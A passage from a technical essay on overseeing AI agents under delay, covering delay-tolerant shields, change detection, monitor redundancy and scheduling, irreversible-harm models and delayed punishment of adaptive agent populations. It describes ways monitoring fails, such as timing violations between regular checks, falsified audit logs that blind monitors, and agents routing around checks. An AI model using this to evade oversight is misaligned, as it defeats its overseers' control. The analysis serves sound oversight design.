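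The exchange works only if the rules of the process stay the same throughout and the overseer remembers the orders that are still on their way. If the model includes costs, they can be counted at a different stage from the one where they arose, but they must be discounted accordingly.

For an overseer that vets individual requests, treating slow reports and slow orders as interchangeable also requires that the overseer can send the gate a list of permitted requests ahead of time and that the gate applies the list immediately. Without this, an overseer with slow reports can still block a bad request immediately using old information, but a slow order to block arrives after the request has gone through.

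### Making the agent wait

Under default-stop, the agent in the row of cells makes one move and then waits until the overseer receives the report of that move, so the overseer always knows where the agent is before permitting the next one. Any delay is safe as long as a single move cannot reach the edge. From 10 cells away, even an agent with $s=9$ could safely make one move.

This guarantee slows the agent down. A move's result reaches the overseer $D$ steps after the move is complete, so the agent makes only one move every $D+1$ steps. With a delay of 8 steps, it works at 11% of its full pace.

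An overseer that counts the permissions it gives can choose a policy between default-continue and strict default-stop by allowing at most $k$ moves whose results it hasn't seen, including the next one. The next move is safe if the last reported distance from the edge is greater than $sk$, and the agent works at a fraction $k/(D+1)$ of its full pace. With $s=2$ and a delay of $D=9$ steps, default-continue is unsafe at 10 cells from the edge, while strict default-stop gives 10% of full pace. Setting $k=4$ is safe at that distance and gives 40%. As the agent gets closer to the edge, the overseer has to lower $k$.

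All of this assumes that nothing gets worse during the wait. An agent that pays invoices can usually wait for an answer, but a car on a level crossing cannot. A commit window also trades speed for safety.

### Building a shield that allows for delay

A *shield* is a filter between an agent and the world that blocks or replaces unsafe moves. Bloem and colleagues introduced shields in 2015 for systems without delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) extended them to late observations, and the thesis develops this work further. In this setting, the shield receives the agent's proposed move immediately, but its information about the rest of the world is old.

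The construction runs as follows.

1. Write down the game: the states, the moves open to each side and the unsafe states.
2. Solve it without delay, which gives the permitted moves in every state.
3. Raise the delay by one step. Take each combination of a last observed state and a list of moves made since. Apply the oldest move on the list, together with every reply the opponent could have made, to find all the states that the next report might show. From each of these, one fewer move is unreported, so the solution for the shorter delay already says what is safe. Permit a move only if that solution permits it in every one of these states.
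4. If a combination has no permitted move left, remove the earlier moves that lead to it. Then find safe opening moves for the period before the first observation arrives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the delay reaches the worst case.
6. Choose a replacement for each forbidden move.

Sometimes a safe strategy exists only if the overseer keeps the list of unreported moves. In one of Cano Córdoba's examples, with a delay of one step, move $b$ may be fatal if the last move was $a$, and $a$ may be fatal if the last move was $b$. The overseer always has a safe move if it remembers its last one, but has none if it has forgotten.

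For the last step, the shield can favour states that are many moves from harm, or states that would remain safe under the longest delay. The present state is unknown, so the shield averages over the possible states, weighting every path equally. That weighting affects how often the shield must intervene later, but not whether the system is safe.

Steps 3 to 5 come from Chen and colleagues (2018, 2021), who showed that a program can always determine whether an overseer has a winning strategy in a safety game with a given delay. One method turns the delayed game into an ordinary game in which each state also carries a queue of the last $D$ moves, but the number of states multiplies with every step of delay. Their incremental method saves work by discarding lost states at each stage, because a state that is lost at a short delay is also lost at a longer one. *Strategies Resilient to Delay* (Fränzle,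 2023) reports that Chen and colleagues left open exactly how hard the problem is to compute.

*On the Existence of Reactive Strategies Resilient to Delay* (2023) separately describes the similarly named "delay games" as a variant of an older type of infinite game. In delay games, the delayed player sees some of the opponent's later moves before replying, so delay is an advantage. Results about these games therefore don't carry over directly to a late overseer.

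### What the guarantee costs

Cano Córdoba measured the effect of delay in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The robot must never collide with the child. The child moves one cell at a time, while the robot can move up to three to compensate for the delay. The results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. One version of the shield gave the robot a list of permitted moves, while another let it propose moves and replaced unsafe ones with moves that led away from harm.

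| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, list of permitted moves | 50.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| Treasures, replacement of unsafe moves | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions, list of permitted moves | 117.4 | 150.4 | 160.1 | 182.2 |
| Interventions, replacement of unsafe moves | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

With three steps of delay, the robot collected about 40% fewer treasures with the list and 37% fewer with replacement. Most of the drop came with the first step. Choosing replacements by the delay they could tolerate gave similar results, and in most states the two rules led to the same move. These figures measure only how much safety reduced the number of treasures collected. The simulated child obeyed the rules that the shield was built on, so the proof had already ruled out collisions.

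The driving tests were more demanding because the simulator's physics differed from the shield's model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and made its standard driver more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car braked or accelerated. The model divided time into half-second steps and deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking. With delays of up to 1.5 seconds, the shield braked earlier and stayed active for longer. It also switched on and off repeatedly, because the worst case it was designed for often did not happen. The cars avoided a collision in every scenario tested.

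In the other scenario, pedestrians could move one metre in any direction per step. The shield sometimes reached a state for which it had no permitted move, because the model rounded positions and speeds. No safety violations followed, but the proof did not cover the car at those moments, so the absence of violations is only ordinary test evidence.

The shields also took longer to compute as the delay grew. The junction shield took 1.5 seconds with no delay, 48 seconds with a two-step delay and 167 seconds with a three-step delay. If each further step multiplied the time by about 3.5, computing the shield for a ten-step delay would take roughly 12 days on the same computer.

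Cano Córdoba acknowledges that planning for the worst case may make a system too cautious to be useful, and that delay makes this worse. The thesis also covers a probabilistic shield, which blocks a move only if the best remaining chance of avoiding harm falls below a set fraction of the best chance available beforehand. This is less intrusive, but limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a move leads to irreversible harm 5% of the time and otherwise returns the system to where it started. A shield with the fraction set at 0.9 would permit this move every time, and an agent that made it 50 times would have only an 8% chance of avoiding harm.

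### When the agent leaves the model

A worst-case shield's guarantee covers every agent it filters, however the agent chooses its moves. The agent may learn, change its goals or try to cause harm, as long as its moves have the effects specified in the model. This makes shields attractive for some self-changing agents. In the row of cells, the overseer's calculation remains valid no matter why the agent changes direction.

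The guarantee fails when the agent changes what its moves can do. An agent that goes from $s=1$ to $s=2$ no longer fits the model, and neither does one that gains a new tool or finds a route around the filter. Cano Córdoba notes that the shield's behaviour is undefined once reality departs from the model. The overseer can allow for some change by planning for a faster agent than the current one, much as the driving model assumes pessimistic braking, but this shortens the tolerable delay from the start.

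Some developers may want to remove the shield after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) trained agents behind shields that rely on at least a partial model of the environment, and found that the agents remained safe after the shields were switched off. Without a shield, though, safety depends on what the agent has learned, and further learning could change that.

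A complete model is also hard to write for an agent with general-purpose tools. The junction model tracks only the positions and speeds of two cars, yet these have about 1.1 million combinations. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a computer has no comparably short list of states and moves. Even if someone can write such a model, the overseer has to revise it and recompute the shield each time the agent's abilities change. Until the overseer notices the change and finishes this work, the old shield may approve moves that are no longer safe.

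## Irreversible events that leave no time to react

A safety game shows whether an overseer can rule harm out completely. If not, the overseer still needs to know how likely the harm is and whether closer monitoring would make it less likely. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study this with a probability model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. They conclude that fast enough monitoring can contain gradual harm, but that no amount of monitoring lowers the probability of an instantaneous, irreversible event. The mathematics behind the second conclusion is sound, but the model's assumptions already contain most of it.

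### Gradual violations and sudden losses

The model describes an agent's riskiness with two or three numbers, written together as $X$. For a trading agent, these might be its exposure, its leverage and the share of its risk budget in use. $X$ normally fluctuates around a usual level $x_0$. At a random time the agent may switch into a violating mode, for example because someone has hidden a malicious instruction in a document it reads. $X$ then begins to drift:

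$$dX_t = \left[-A(X_t-x_0)+\zeta_t\,\mu-u_t\right]dt+\text{noise}.$$

Here $A$ is how strongly $X$ returns to its usual level, and $\zeta_t$ is 1 in the violating mode and 0 otherwise. The drift has direction and speed $\mu$, and $u_t$ is the overseer's correction. The overseer can also reset $X$, for instance by rolling back a branch of code or closing a trading position. The agent is out of compliance when any part of $X$ passes its limit, but the overseer can still bring it back into compliance. The drift moves $X$ towards the limit at a roughly steady speed, whereas the deviation in feedback theory grew in proportion to itself.

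Irreversible harm, such as wiring money or deleting a production database, is a separate event. It is a sudden jump into an absorbing state and occurs at hazard rate $\Lambda$. This rate does not depend on $X$, so an agent close to its leverage limit is no more likely to cause an irreversible loss than one far below it.

The overseer's monitors take noisy readings at intervals of $\Delta$. They can measure $X$ or the agent's attempted actions, such as draft orders and proposed edits. Attempts are the better signal because an overseer who holds $X$ near its usual level also removes the evidence of a violation from $X$. In the simulations, monitors that read attempts took about 1.3 sampling intervals to detect a violation, however slowly $X$ responded, while those that read $X$ took longer the more slowly it responded.

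### The least time it takes to notice a change

Even with instant logs, an observation delay remains because a single odd entry rarely shows that an agent has changed. The overseer has to gather evidence over several tasks, and acting on less evidence causes more false alarms. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describes the goal as minimizing the average delay after a change while keeping the average time between false alarms above a set minimum.

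The standard alarm rule keeps a running score. After each task, the overseer works out how much more probable the log entry is for a changed agent than for an unchanged one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. If the score falls below zero, the overseer resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold $h$. While the agent is unchanged, false alarms come about $e^h$ tasks apart, so an average gap of $\gamma$ tasks requires $h=\ln\gamma$. After the change, the score rises by an average of $I$ per task, and the mean delay is about

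$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}.$$

Here $I$ is the information per task, measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) shows that simple rules of this kind are asymptotically optimal, meaning no rule can do appreciably better when false alarms are rare.

Suppose the overseer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, and each task yields 0.05 nats of information, roughly what a warning sign provides if it appears in 10% of normal tasks and 21% of tasks after the change. The mean delay in detecting the change is then $9.21/0.05$, or about 184 tasks. At 100 tasks a day, that is almost two days, even if the overseer reads every entry immediately. Accepting ten times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only 46 tasks. Doubling the information per task shortens it by 92, so better evidence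 usually helps more than a more sensitive alarm.

Actual detectors can be much slower than this floor. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculated the floor for detecting when a language model starts making up facts partway through an answer. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the floor was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Counting the misses, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the available information. The floor is uncertain because Itkin estimated the available information with a simple statistical model that fits this kind of data poorly.

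Self-change makes detection harder in a way that the formula leaves out. Pollak's version assumes that the overseer knows how observations are distributed before and after the change, but a self-changing agent has no fixed distribution before the change. An overseer who keeps updating the picture of normal behaviour may gradually absorb a harmful drift into it, while one who never updates it will get false alarms from harmless changes.

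### Adding monitors and staggering them

More monitors provide more evidence only if they make different mistakes. Suppose $N$ monitors each have error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. Nagaraj and Lee show that the average of their readings has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right),$$

which never falls below $r\sigma^2$. Take the overseer who needs 184 tasks with one monitor, and assume normally distributed errors with $r=0.5$. Five monitors cut the delay to about 110 tasks, but no number of monitors can bring it below 92.

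In the paper's example, five monitors all parse the same audit log, so a falsified log blinds all five at once. This is worse than the formula suggests, because the formula describes shared random error, which slows detection but does not stop it. A deliberately falsified log can omit every sign of the violation.

Monitors can also all miss the same change because none of them measures it. Suppose every monitor of a coding agent counts destructive operations but none records what they act on. The agent could switch from deleting files on a scratch branch to deleting them on the main branch without changing the count. Adding more counters would not reveal the switch unless it affected something else the monitors measure, so the overseer needs a monitor that records what each operation acts on.

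An attacker may also take over some of the monitors. One compromised monitor can shift the average reading by any amount, but the median stays within the range of the honest readings as long as fewer than half of the monitors are compromised. The median uses honest readings less efficiently, so gathering the same evidence takes about 57% longer than with an average.

Monitors can look at the same moment or take turns. Nagaraj and Lee compare schedules with the same total number of looks and find that all take the same average time to gather the evidence. The schedules differ in the longest gap between looks. Suppose six monitors each look once an hour. The longest gap is 60 minutes if they look together and 10 minutes if they take turns at equal intervals. If each looks at independent random times, the longest gap over a month is typically about 84 minutes.

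An agent that knows a regular schedule could time its violation to fall between checks. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend that the monitors take turns, with each check shifted randomly within its slot. This limits the gap to 20 minutes in this example and makes the exact times hard to predict. Staggering doesn't fix a shared blind spot, because a lasting error is present whenever the monitors check. If a shared error changes from moment to moment, staggering also speeds up detection, because the monitors no longer all make the same mistake at once. The finding that the schedules are equally fast therefore holds only if the monitors' errors are independent.

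### How often the overseer has to look

To contain a gradual violation, the overseer has to notice it and correct it before the drift reaches the limit. The mean observation delay in the model is

$$T_{\text{obs}}=\Delta\left(\frac12+\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{I}\right),$$

where $I$ is now the information per look and $\alpha$ is the tolerated false-alarm level, which plays the role of $1/\gamma$. The half interval is the average wait for the next look. Let $\tau$ be the action delay, $g$ the distance to the limit and $\nu$ the speed of the drift. The overseer can contain the violation if

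$$T_{\text{obs}}+\tau<\frac{g}{\nu}.$$

Nagaraj and Lee call this a Nyquist condition, after the signal-processing rule that a recorder must sample a signal fast enough to capture it. The observation delay is proportional to $\Delta$, so the condition sets a minimum observation rate.

The worked example is a trading agent whose leverage a monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. Each check yields 0.2 nats of evidence, the false-alarm level is 1 in 1,000 and a correction takes effect after 0.05 seconds. The mean observation delay is $0.1\times(0.5+6.91/0.2)$, or about 3.5 seconds. Leverage starts 2 units below its limit and rises by 0.1 units per second, so it reaches the limit after 20 seconds. On average, the correction takes effect before leverage has risen a fifth of the way to the limit. If the monitor checks only every 30 seconds, the mean observation delay is more than 17 minutes, and the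 correction comes long after leverage has passed the limit. To keep the mean observation delay plus the correction time within 20 seconds, the monitor has to check at least every 0.57 seconds.

When the monitor checks every 30 seconds, it fails mainly because an alarm requires about 35 checks' worth of evidence. Nagaraj and Lee attribute the failure to leverage reaching its limit before the next check, but that would happen only about a third of the time. A monitor that could recognise the violation from a single check would catch it in time in about two thirds of cases, even at this interval.

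Meeting the condition narrowly isn't enough. If the reaction delay exactly equals $g/\nu$, random fluctuations carry at least half of the violations past the limit before the correction arrives. The full result, which Nagaraj and Lee call the bridge lemma, therefore works with probabilities. Let $q(R)$ be the chance that the drift reaches the limit within a reaction delay $R$. Over a period $T$,

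$$P(\text{breach})\lesssim p_{\text{normal}}+P(\text{violation})\,\mathbb{E}[q(R)]+\left(1-e^{-\Lambda T}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{normal}}$ is the chance that $X$ passes its limit through ordinary fluctuation, and the last term is the chance of a sudden irreversible event. Faster detection lowers only the middle term.

Nagaraj and Lee tested these formulas in simulations of the same model. The simulated chance of crossing the limit stayed within 0.008 of the formula for $q$. The detection delay rose with the alarm threshold at a rate within 2.1% of the prediction, although the delay itself differed from the prediction by about 14%. Nagaraj and Lee also divided deployments into those that monitoring can contain and those that it can't, and this division agreed with the bridge lemma in 97% of cases. They acknowledge that the two calculations share the same underlying surface, so this agreement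 is weak confirmation. The simulations show that the algebra is right, but they aren't evidence about actual agents because every parameter value is illustrative.

In one of their examples, Nagaraj and Lee count a coding agent as suitable for monitoring because detection takes about 46 seconds and the drift takes 100 seconds to reach the limit. The same example sets the hazard rate of irreversible events at one per day, which gives a 63% chance of at least one such event within a day. They specify that monitoring is feasible only for the reversible risks, but an operator who read only the verdict "feasible" could badly underestimate the risk from this agent.

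### When no policy makes a difference

For sudden irreversible events, Nagaraj and Lee assume that the event takes no time and that its hazard rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent (Assumption 4.12). Nothing the overseer does while the agent runs changes the hazard rate, or whether the agent is in its violating mode. It follows that the probability of at least one irreversible event in a period $T$ is

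$$1-e^{-\Lambda T}$$

under every runtime policy (Corollary 4.13). The number of monitors, the alarm threshold, the schedule and the overseer's authority make no difference.

A runtime policy uses past observations to choose corrections, which change $X$. By assumption, the timing of the irreversible event does not depend on $X$ or on the corrections. The number of events therefore follows the same Poisson distribution under every policy, with mean $\Lambda T$, and the probability of no event is $e^{-\Lambda T}$.

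With a hazard rate of 1% per month, for example, the chance of a loss within a year is 11.3%. It remains 11.3% if the overseer installs ten times as many monitors. If the company halves the hazard rate by removing some of the agent's permissions before it runs, the chance falls to 5.8%.

In the simulations, this probability varied by no more than 0.004 across all the policies tested. This was inevitable because the program drew the times of the irreversible events independently of the overseer's actions. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and call the exercise an illustration.

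### What the assumption already contains

The result doesn't follow just from the event being instantaneous. Suppose an agent can make irreversible payments only while it is running, and the overseer shuts it down halfway through the year. With a hazard rate of 1% per month, the shutdown reduces the chance of a loss that year from 11.3% to 5.8%, even though the payments are instantaneous and the overseer has no warning of any of them. Nagaraj and Lee exclude this case by assuming that runtime actions cannot change the hazard rate, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

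They defend it by arguing that a halt helps only if it comes before the event, and that the overseer learns of the event only when it happens. This shows that the overseer cannot time a halt to stop one particular payment, but a halt made for some other reason could still have an effect. Their own list of runtime corrections includes revoking an agent's permissions. By their definition, revoking the permission to make payments lowers the hazard rate, whether someone does it before the agent starts or on its tenth day.

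The result also weakens if the hazard rate depends on the agent's state, because reaction delay then affects the chance of a loss even though each loss is instantaneous. Suppose irreversible losses occur only after the agent's behaviour has changed for the worse, and then at an average rate of one per 1,000 tasks. An overseer who takes 184 tasks to notice the change and then stops the agent immediately faces a 17% chance of a loss before the stop. At one loss per 100 tasks, the chance is 84%. Without oversight, a loss would be almost certain in the long run.

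Nagaraj and Lee consider a hazard rate that depends on the agent's mode. To preserve their result, they assume that the overseer cannot change the mode, and they base their lower bound on the smallest hazard rate in any mode. If the hazard rate is zero when the agent behaves normally, the lower bound is also zero, so it guarantees no minimum risk above zero.

A visible precursor, such as Monday's rule in the invoice case, gives the overseer a similar opportunity, no matter how quickly the payment goes through. It helps only if the overseer recognises it in time, and the statistical limit on detection may prevent that.

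The impossibility result still holds in a narrower but important set of cases. For example, an agent that is otherwise working normally may mistype an account number in a single transfer that becomes final at once. There is no earlier sign of trouble, so the overseer has no reason to stop the agent beforehand. Adding monitors that check transfers afterward does not reduce this risk.

### Creating a commit window

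A company can often delay the point at which an action becomes final. Banks delay settlement, and software can require a second confirmation before it deletes a database. Nagaraj and Lee agree that their assumption fails when there is such a commit window, and that runtime control becomes more effective as the window grows longer than the reaction delay. They still classify these measures as prevention, because someone has to build them into the system in advance.

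This classification treats the overseer's work at runtime as prevention. Designers build the window, but it stops a bad payment only if someone cancels the payment before the window closes, so a 24-hour delay with no reviewer only postpones the loss by a day.

Suppose that an action becomes final 24 hours after the agent starts it, and that the overseer's reaction times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $m$ hours. The overseer then stops a fraction $1-e^{-24/m}$ of harmful actions in time.

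| Mean reaction time | Stopped within 24 hours | Window needed to stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 95% | 37 hours |
| 24 hours | 63% | 4.6 days |
| 72 hours | 28% | 13.8 days |

These figures assume that the overseer eventually recognises every harmful action. They also depend on how much reaction times vary. If they didn't vary at all, an overseer who took 8 hours would stop every harmful action, and one who took 72 hours would stop none. As with the probabilistic shield, the remaining 5% adds up if the danger recurs.

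With default-stop, the agent waits until the overseer answers, so a slow answer delays the action without making it less safe. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves a version of this for software that checks each of an agent's actions before releasing it. No unsafe action takes effect if every action goes through the check, the check rejects every unsafe one, and the software blocks an action whenever the check rejects it or fails. The software must also check and release actions one at a time. Otherwise, two payments of $60 could each pass a check against a $100 limit and together exceed it. Ferrando agrees with Nagaraj and Lee that a verdict cannot prevent an action that has already been released.

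The two results are compatible because they describe different arrangements, though both can be called "monitoring". *The Two Boundaries* (2026) calls a monitor that can block actions "no longer a monitor" but a governance boundary. On that definition, monitoring cannot prevent harm, because anything that prevents harm counts as something else. For an operator, the label matters less than whether the check comes before the action takes effect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) treats this timing as the most consequential choice in building such a system, and warns that an agent able to run code might write its own way around the check. Ferrando's proof does not cover actions that bypass the check this way.

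Holding every action would make many agents too slow to be useful. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests tracing which of an agent's planned actions depend on one another, so the agent can continue unrelated work while one action waits. It also argues that reviewing irreversible actions only afterwards is not enough if they leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Some apparently irreversible actions can be made reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before an agent overwrites a file or changes a database, so that the overseer can restore the earlier state. This lengthens the harm time without making the agent wait. It works only for things the company controls, since restoring a mailbox does not recall an email already delivered to someone else. For irreversible actions outside the company's systems, *Parallax* recommends human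 approval beforehand.

If the agent is unable to take an action, the overseer doesn't have to react in time to stop it. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of trading firms that set a hard limit on order size at the gateway to the exchange, because nobody can undo an oversized trade once it has gone through. However, the agent then can't take the action even when it would be useful.

This protection lasts only until the agent gains another way to cause the same harm, so the overseer still has to watch for new abilities.

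## Simulated populations that adapt to late punishment

An overseer of many agents often cannot correct each one directly, so it sets penalties and relies on the agents to change their behaviour to avoid them. An online marketplace does this when it fines automated sellers for misleading listings. If today's fines reflect last month's listings, misleading listings are profitable while the fines are still low, and the heaviest fines arrive after many sellers have already reformed.

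*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, a May 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Igor Itkin, studies this situation with an equation and a simulation. The equation gives an exact critical delay for a simple population, and the simulation tests whether delay also destabilizes agents that learn from experience.

### The delayed equation

In the equation, each agent behaves either in an ordinary way or "radically", meaning with more autonomy than the overseer wants. Let $x$ be the radical share of the population and $T$ the overseer's reaction delay. Then

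$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\left[a-C\,p\big(x(t-T)\big)\right].$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ represents imitation. Change is fastest in a mixed population and stops when everyone behaves alike, because there is no other behaviour to copy. The bracket is the average advantage of behaving radically. Here $a$ is what a radical agent earns over an ordinary one before any punishment, $C$ is the cost of a punishment, and $p$ is the probability that the overseer punishes a radical agent. This probability depends on the radical share as it was $T$ ago. (The letter $a$ stood for the drift rate in feedback theory, and $k$, which comes next, stood for the gain.)

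The probability follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-x_c)}}.$$

At the threshold $x_c$, the overseer punishes radical agents half the time. The sharpness $k$ determines how abruptly the overseer moves from tolerance to punishment as the share passes $x_c$.

The population is at rest when both kinds of behaviour pay equally, which happens when $p=a/C$. Solving for the share gives

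$$x^*=x_c+\frac1k\ln\frac{a}{C-a}.$$

This resting point is stable when punishment is not delayed. If the radical share rises above it, punishment becomes more likely, which makes radical behaviour less rewarding, and the share falls back.

To find the effect of delay, let $u=x-x^*$ be a small deviation. The bracket is zero at the resting point, so small changes in $x(1-x)$ have no effect at first order, and only the change in punishment matters. This leaves

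$$\frac{du}{dt}=-b\,u(t-T),\qquad b=C\,x^*(1-x^*)\,p'(x^*),$$

which is the feedback model without drift, with $b$ as the gain, so it is stable when $bT<\pi/2$. The slope of the S-curve at the resting point is $p'(x^*)=k\,\frac aC\left(1-\frac aC\right)$. Substituting this into $b$ gives the critical delay,

$$T_c=\frac{\pi}{2\,k\,a\,x^*(1-x^*)\left(1-\frac aC\right)}.$$

In Itkin's worked case, $a=2$, $C=7$, $k=10$ and $x_c=0.72$. The two behaviours have equal payoffs when the overseer punishes with probability 2/7, or about 29%. The resting share is $0.72+0.1\ln 0.4$, or about 0.63, and the critical delay is about 0.47. The time unit is arbitrary, but a small group of unpunished radicals doubles every 0.35 units, so the overseer can tolerate a delay of about 1.4 doubling times.

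### Sharper punishment and larger swings

Greater sharpness ($k$) raises the gain, meaning that the probability of punishment changes more for the same change in the radical share. With $k=10$, an increase in the radical share from 63% to 64% raises the probability of punishment by about 2 percentage points. With $k=20$, a similar increase near the resting point raises it by about 4. When punishment is delayed, the sharper overseer therefore responds twice as strongly to a deviation that may already have disappeared. The critical delay is 0.88 with $k=5$, 0.47 with $k=10$ and 0.25 with $k=20$. In this example, the population also settles at a lower radical share with $k=5$ (54%) than with $k=20$ (67%), because the less sharp overseer starts punishing well below the threshold.

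Doubling the punishment from 7 to 14 lowers the resting radical share from 63% to 54%, but it also lowers the critical delay from 0.47 to 0.37. An overseer that responds to a high radical share by doubling the punishment could therefore destabilize a steady population.

At the critical delay, the swings have a period four times the delay, so punishment peaks just as the radical share has returned to its resting point.

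In the linear model, swings beyond the critical delay grow without limit. Here they can't, because a share must stay between 0 and 1 and the overseer cannot punish with a probability above 1. Itkin proves that, for every S-curve of this form, the swings start from zero size and grow continuously as the delay increases past its critical value. The swings are therefore small when the delay is just past that value. They are also stable, so nearby starting points lead to the same cycle. The proof reduces the delayed equation to its behaviour near the critical delay and shows that the coefficient governing the size of the swings always has the stabilizing sign. In numerical integration of the full equation, the swings also began at the predicted delay.

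This is less reassuring at longer delays. At 1.5 times the critical delay, a sharp enough response makes the population swing almost from one extreme to the other, which is still "bounded" in the mathematical sense.

Ben-Khalifa, El-Azouzi and Hayel (2017), in *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays*, derived which way the swings develop in games whose payoffs change linearly with the population mix, although Itkin presents earlier work as having only observed this numerically. They found that the size of the swings grows with the square root of the excess delay, so it increases quickly at first. Itkin's result extends theirs to an overseer with a threshold.

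### 240 agents on a network

The simulation replaces the equation's identical agents with 240 separate ones in six communities of 40. Links are common within a community and rare between communities. At each step, an agent behaves loyally, moderately or radically, which counts as 0, 1 or 2 units of activity. A more active agent earns more, especially if its neighbours are active, but it also loses more when punished.

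The overseer computes an alarm level by averaging activity across the population, giving more weight to agents that are easier to see. It then punishes at random, with probabilities that depend on the alarm level some number of steps earlier. Most experiments use the same fixed rule.

Itkin compares three kinds of agent. Fixed agents ignore their surroundings and choose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour with probabilities of 65%, 27% and 8%. Reactive agents follow a threshold rule based on the delayed alarm, their neighbours and whether the overseer has just punished them, but they remember nothing between steps. The third kind uses Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation and updates it after every step. The table covers 36 situations, and the agent tries a random action 8% of the time.

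Each run lasts 500 steps, and each condition has 50 runs with different random seeds. A run counts as "runaway" if the radical share exceeds 40% at any point in the second half of the run. The central experiment tests every combination of delay and agent design, with sharpness set to 10.

| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Q-learning agents | Reactive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
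| 4 | 0% | 18% | 80% |
| 8 | 0% | 32% | 96% |
| 14 | 0% | 50% | 96% |
| 20 | 0% | 66% | 96% |

*Share of runs that became runaway, by delay and agent design.*

The reactive agents changed abruptly, with 90% of their runs stable at a delay of two steps and 62% runaway at three. With Q-learning agents, the share of runaway runs rose gradually, and its 95% confidence interval at 20 steps is 52% to 78%. Itkin suggests that random actions, the option of moderate behaviour and the loose links between communities keep these agents from swinging in unison. An overseer of such a population might see the swings get gradually worse as its delays lengthen, without any clear boundary.

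### Reactivity and learning

Itkin concludes that reactivity to late signals drives the instability, and that learning partly protects against it. When the alarm drops, most reactive agents immediately become radical, and the punishment arrives several steps later. A Q-learning agent has learned that radical behaviour was punished in the past, so a single low alarm changes its behaviour less. On this view, an overseer should shorten its delays before trying to restrict the agents' ability to learn.

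The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion. Delay matters only if the population responds to the overseer's signal, and the reactive agents show that it can matter a great deal. But the fixed agents are a weak comparison. Runaway would require 96 of them to be radical at once, and on average only about 19 are. They are also immune to late punishment only because no punishment affects them, which an overseer would not want.

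The claim about learning is less well supported. Besides having memory, Q-learning agents sometimes act at random and each builds its own table, while the reactive agents all share one rule. Either difference could break up a synchronized swing, so isolating the effect of memory would require varying it alone. The comparison also covers only one reactive rule and one simple learner, neither of which resembles a language model that can reason about when the overseer will next look.

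Learning also helped only at some delays. Without delay, all the reactive runs were stable, but only about 42% of the Q-learning runs were, and the rest either swung noticeably or ran away. Reactive agents became more dangerous than Q-learning agents only when the delay reached about three steps. The protection from learning then weakened as the delay grew. In a separate series with a sharpness of 20, Q-learning agents ran away in 72% of runs at a delay of 30 steps.

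The three designs ranked in the same order when Itkin moved the runaway threshold and when the network was denser, but the percentages changed a lot. At a delay of 20 steps, reactive agents ran away in every run with the threshold at 30% and in 64% of runs with it at 50%. On the denser network, they ran away in 27% of runs even without delay.

### Sharpness and a learning overseer in the simulation

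The simulation also tested whether a sharper response makes late punishment more dangerous. With Q-learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway rose from 16% of runs at a sharpness of 3 to 28% at 7 and 52% at 10. It then levelled off, reaching only 64% at a sharpness of 40.

Itkin attributes the levelling off to the population already being far past its critical delay, so that further sharpening adds little. That can't be the whole explanation, because sharpening also made little difference at short delays. At a delay of 4 steps, runaway was 18% with a sharpness of 10 and 20% with a sharpness of 20, and at 8 steps it was 32% and 36%. By the formula, doubling the sharpness should roughly halve the critical delay, and these short delays leave plenty of room for that effect to appear. With 50 runs per condition, a modest effect could go unnoticed, but the formula is at best a rough guide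 to how learning agents respond.

The equation and the simulation also describe different populations. The equation's resting share of 63% is above the 40% line, so that population would count as runaway in the simulation even with no delay and no swings. In the simulation, the average radical share over the second half never exceeded 30%, even in runaway runs. The simulation's delays are also measured in steps, which don't convert to the equation's time units.

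Correcting the population only at intervals in itself makes it less stable. When Itkin solved the equation with longer time steps, the range of safe delays shrank, because an overseer who acts at intervals keeps applying an old correction until the next one. In the worked case, a step of one time unit would multiply each small deviation by about −2.3, so the population would be unstable even if every correction used up-to-date information.

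In a final experiment, the overseer was itself a Q-learning agent that chose among six levels of punishment, with the same 6-step delay as before. It incurred a penalty for radical behaviour and a smaller one for using force. Runaway fell from 32% of runs to 20%, while runs with smaller swings rose from 32% to 40%. With 50 runs in each condition, the 12-percentage-point drop in runaway could be due to chance. Itkin treats the result as exploratory and notes a flaw in the setup: part of the overseer's learning rule used the current alarm instead of the delayed one. The experiment therefore leaves open whether an overseer can learn to compensate for its own delay.

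### What an irreversible level would change

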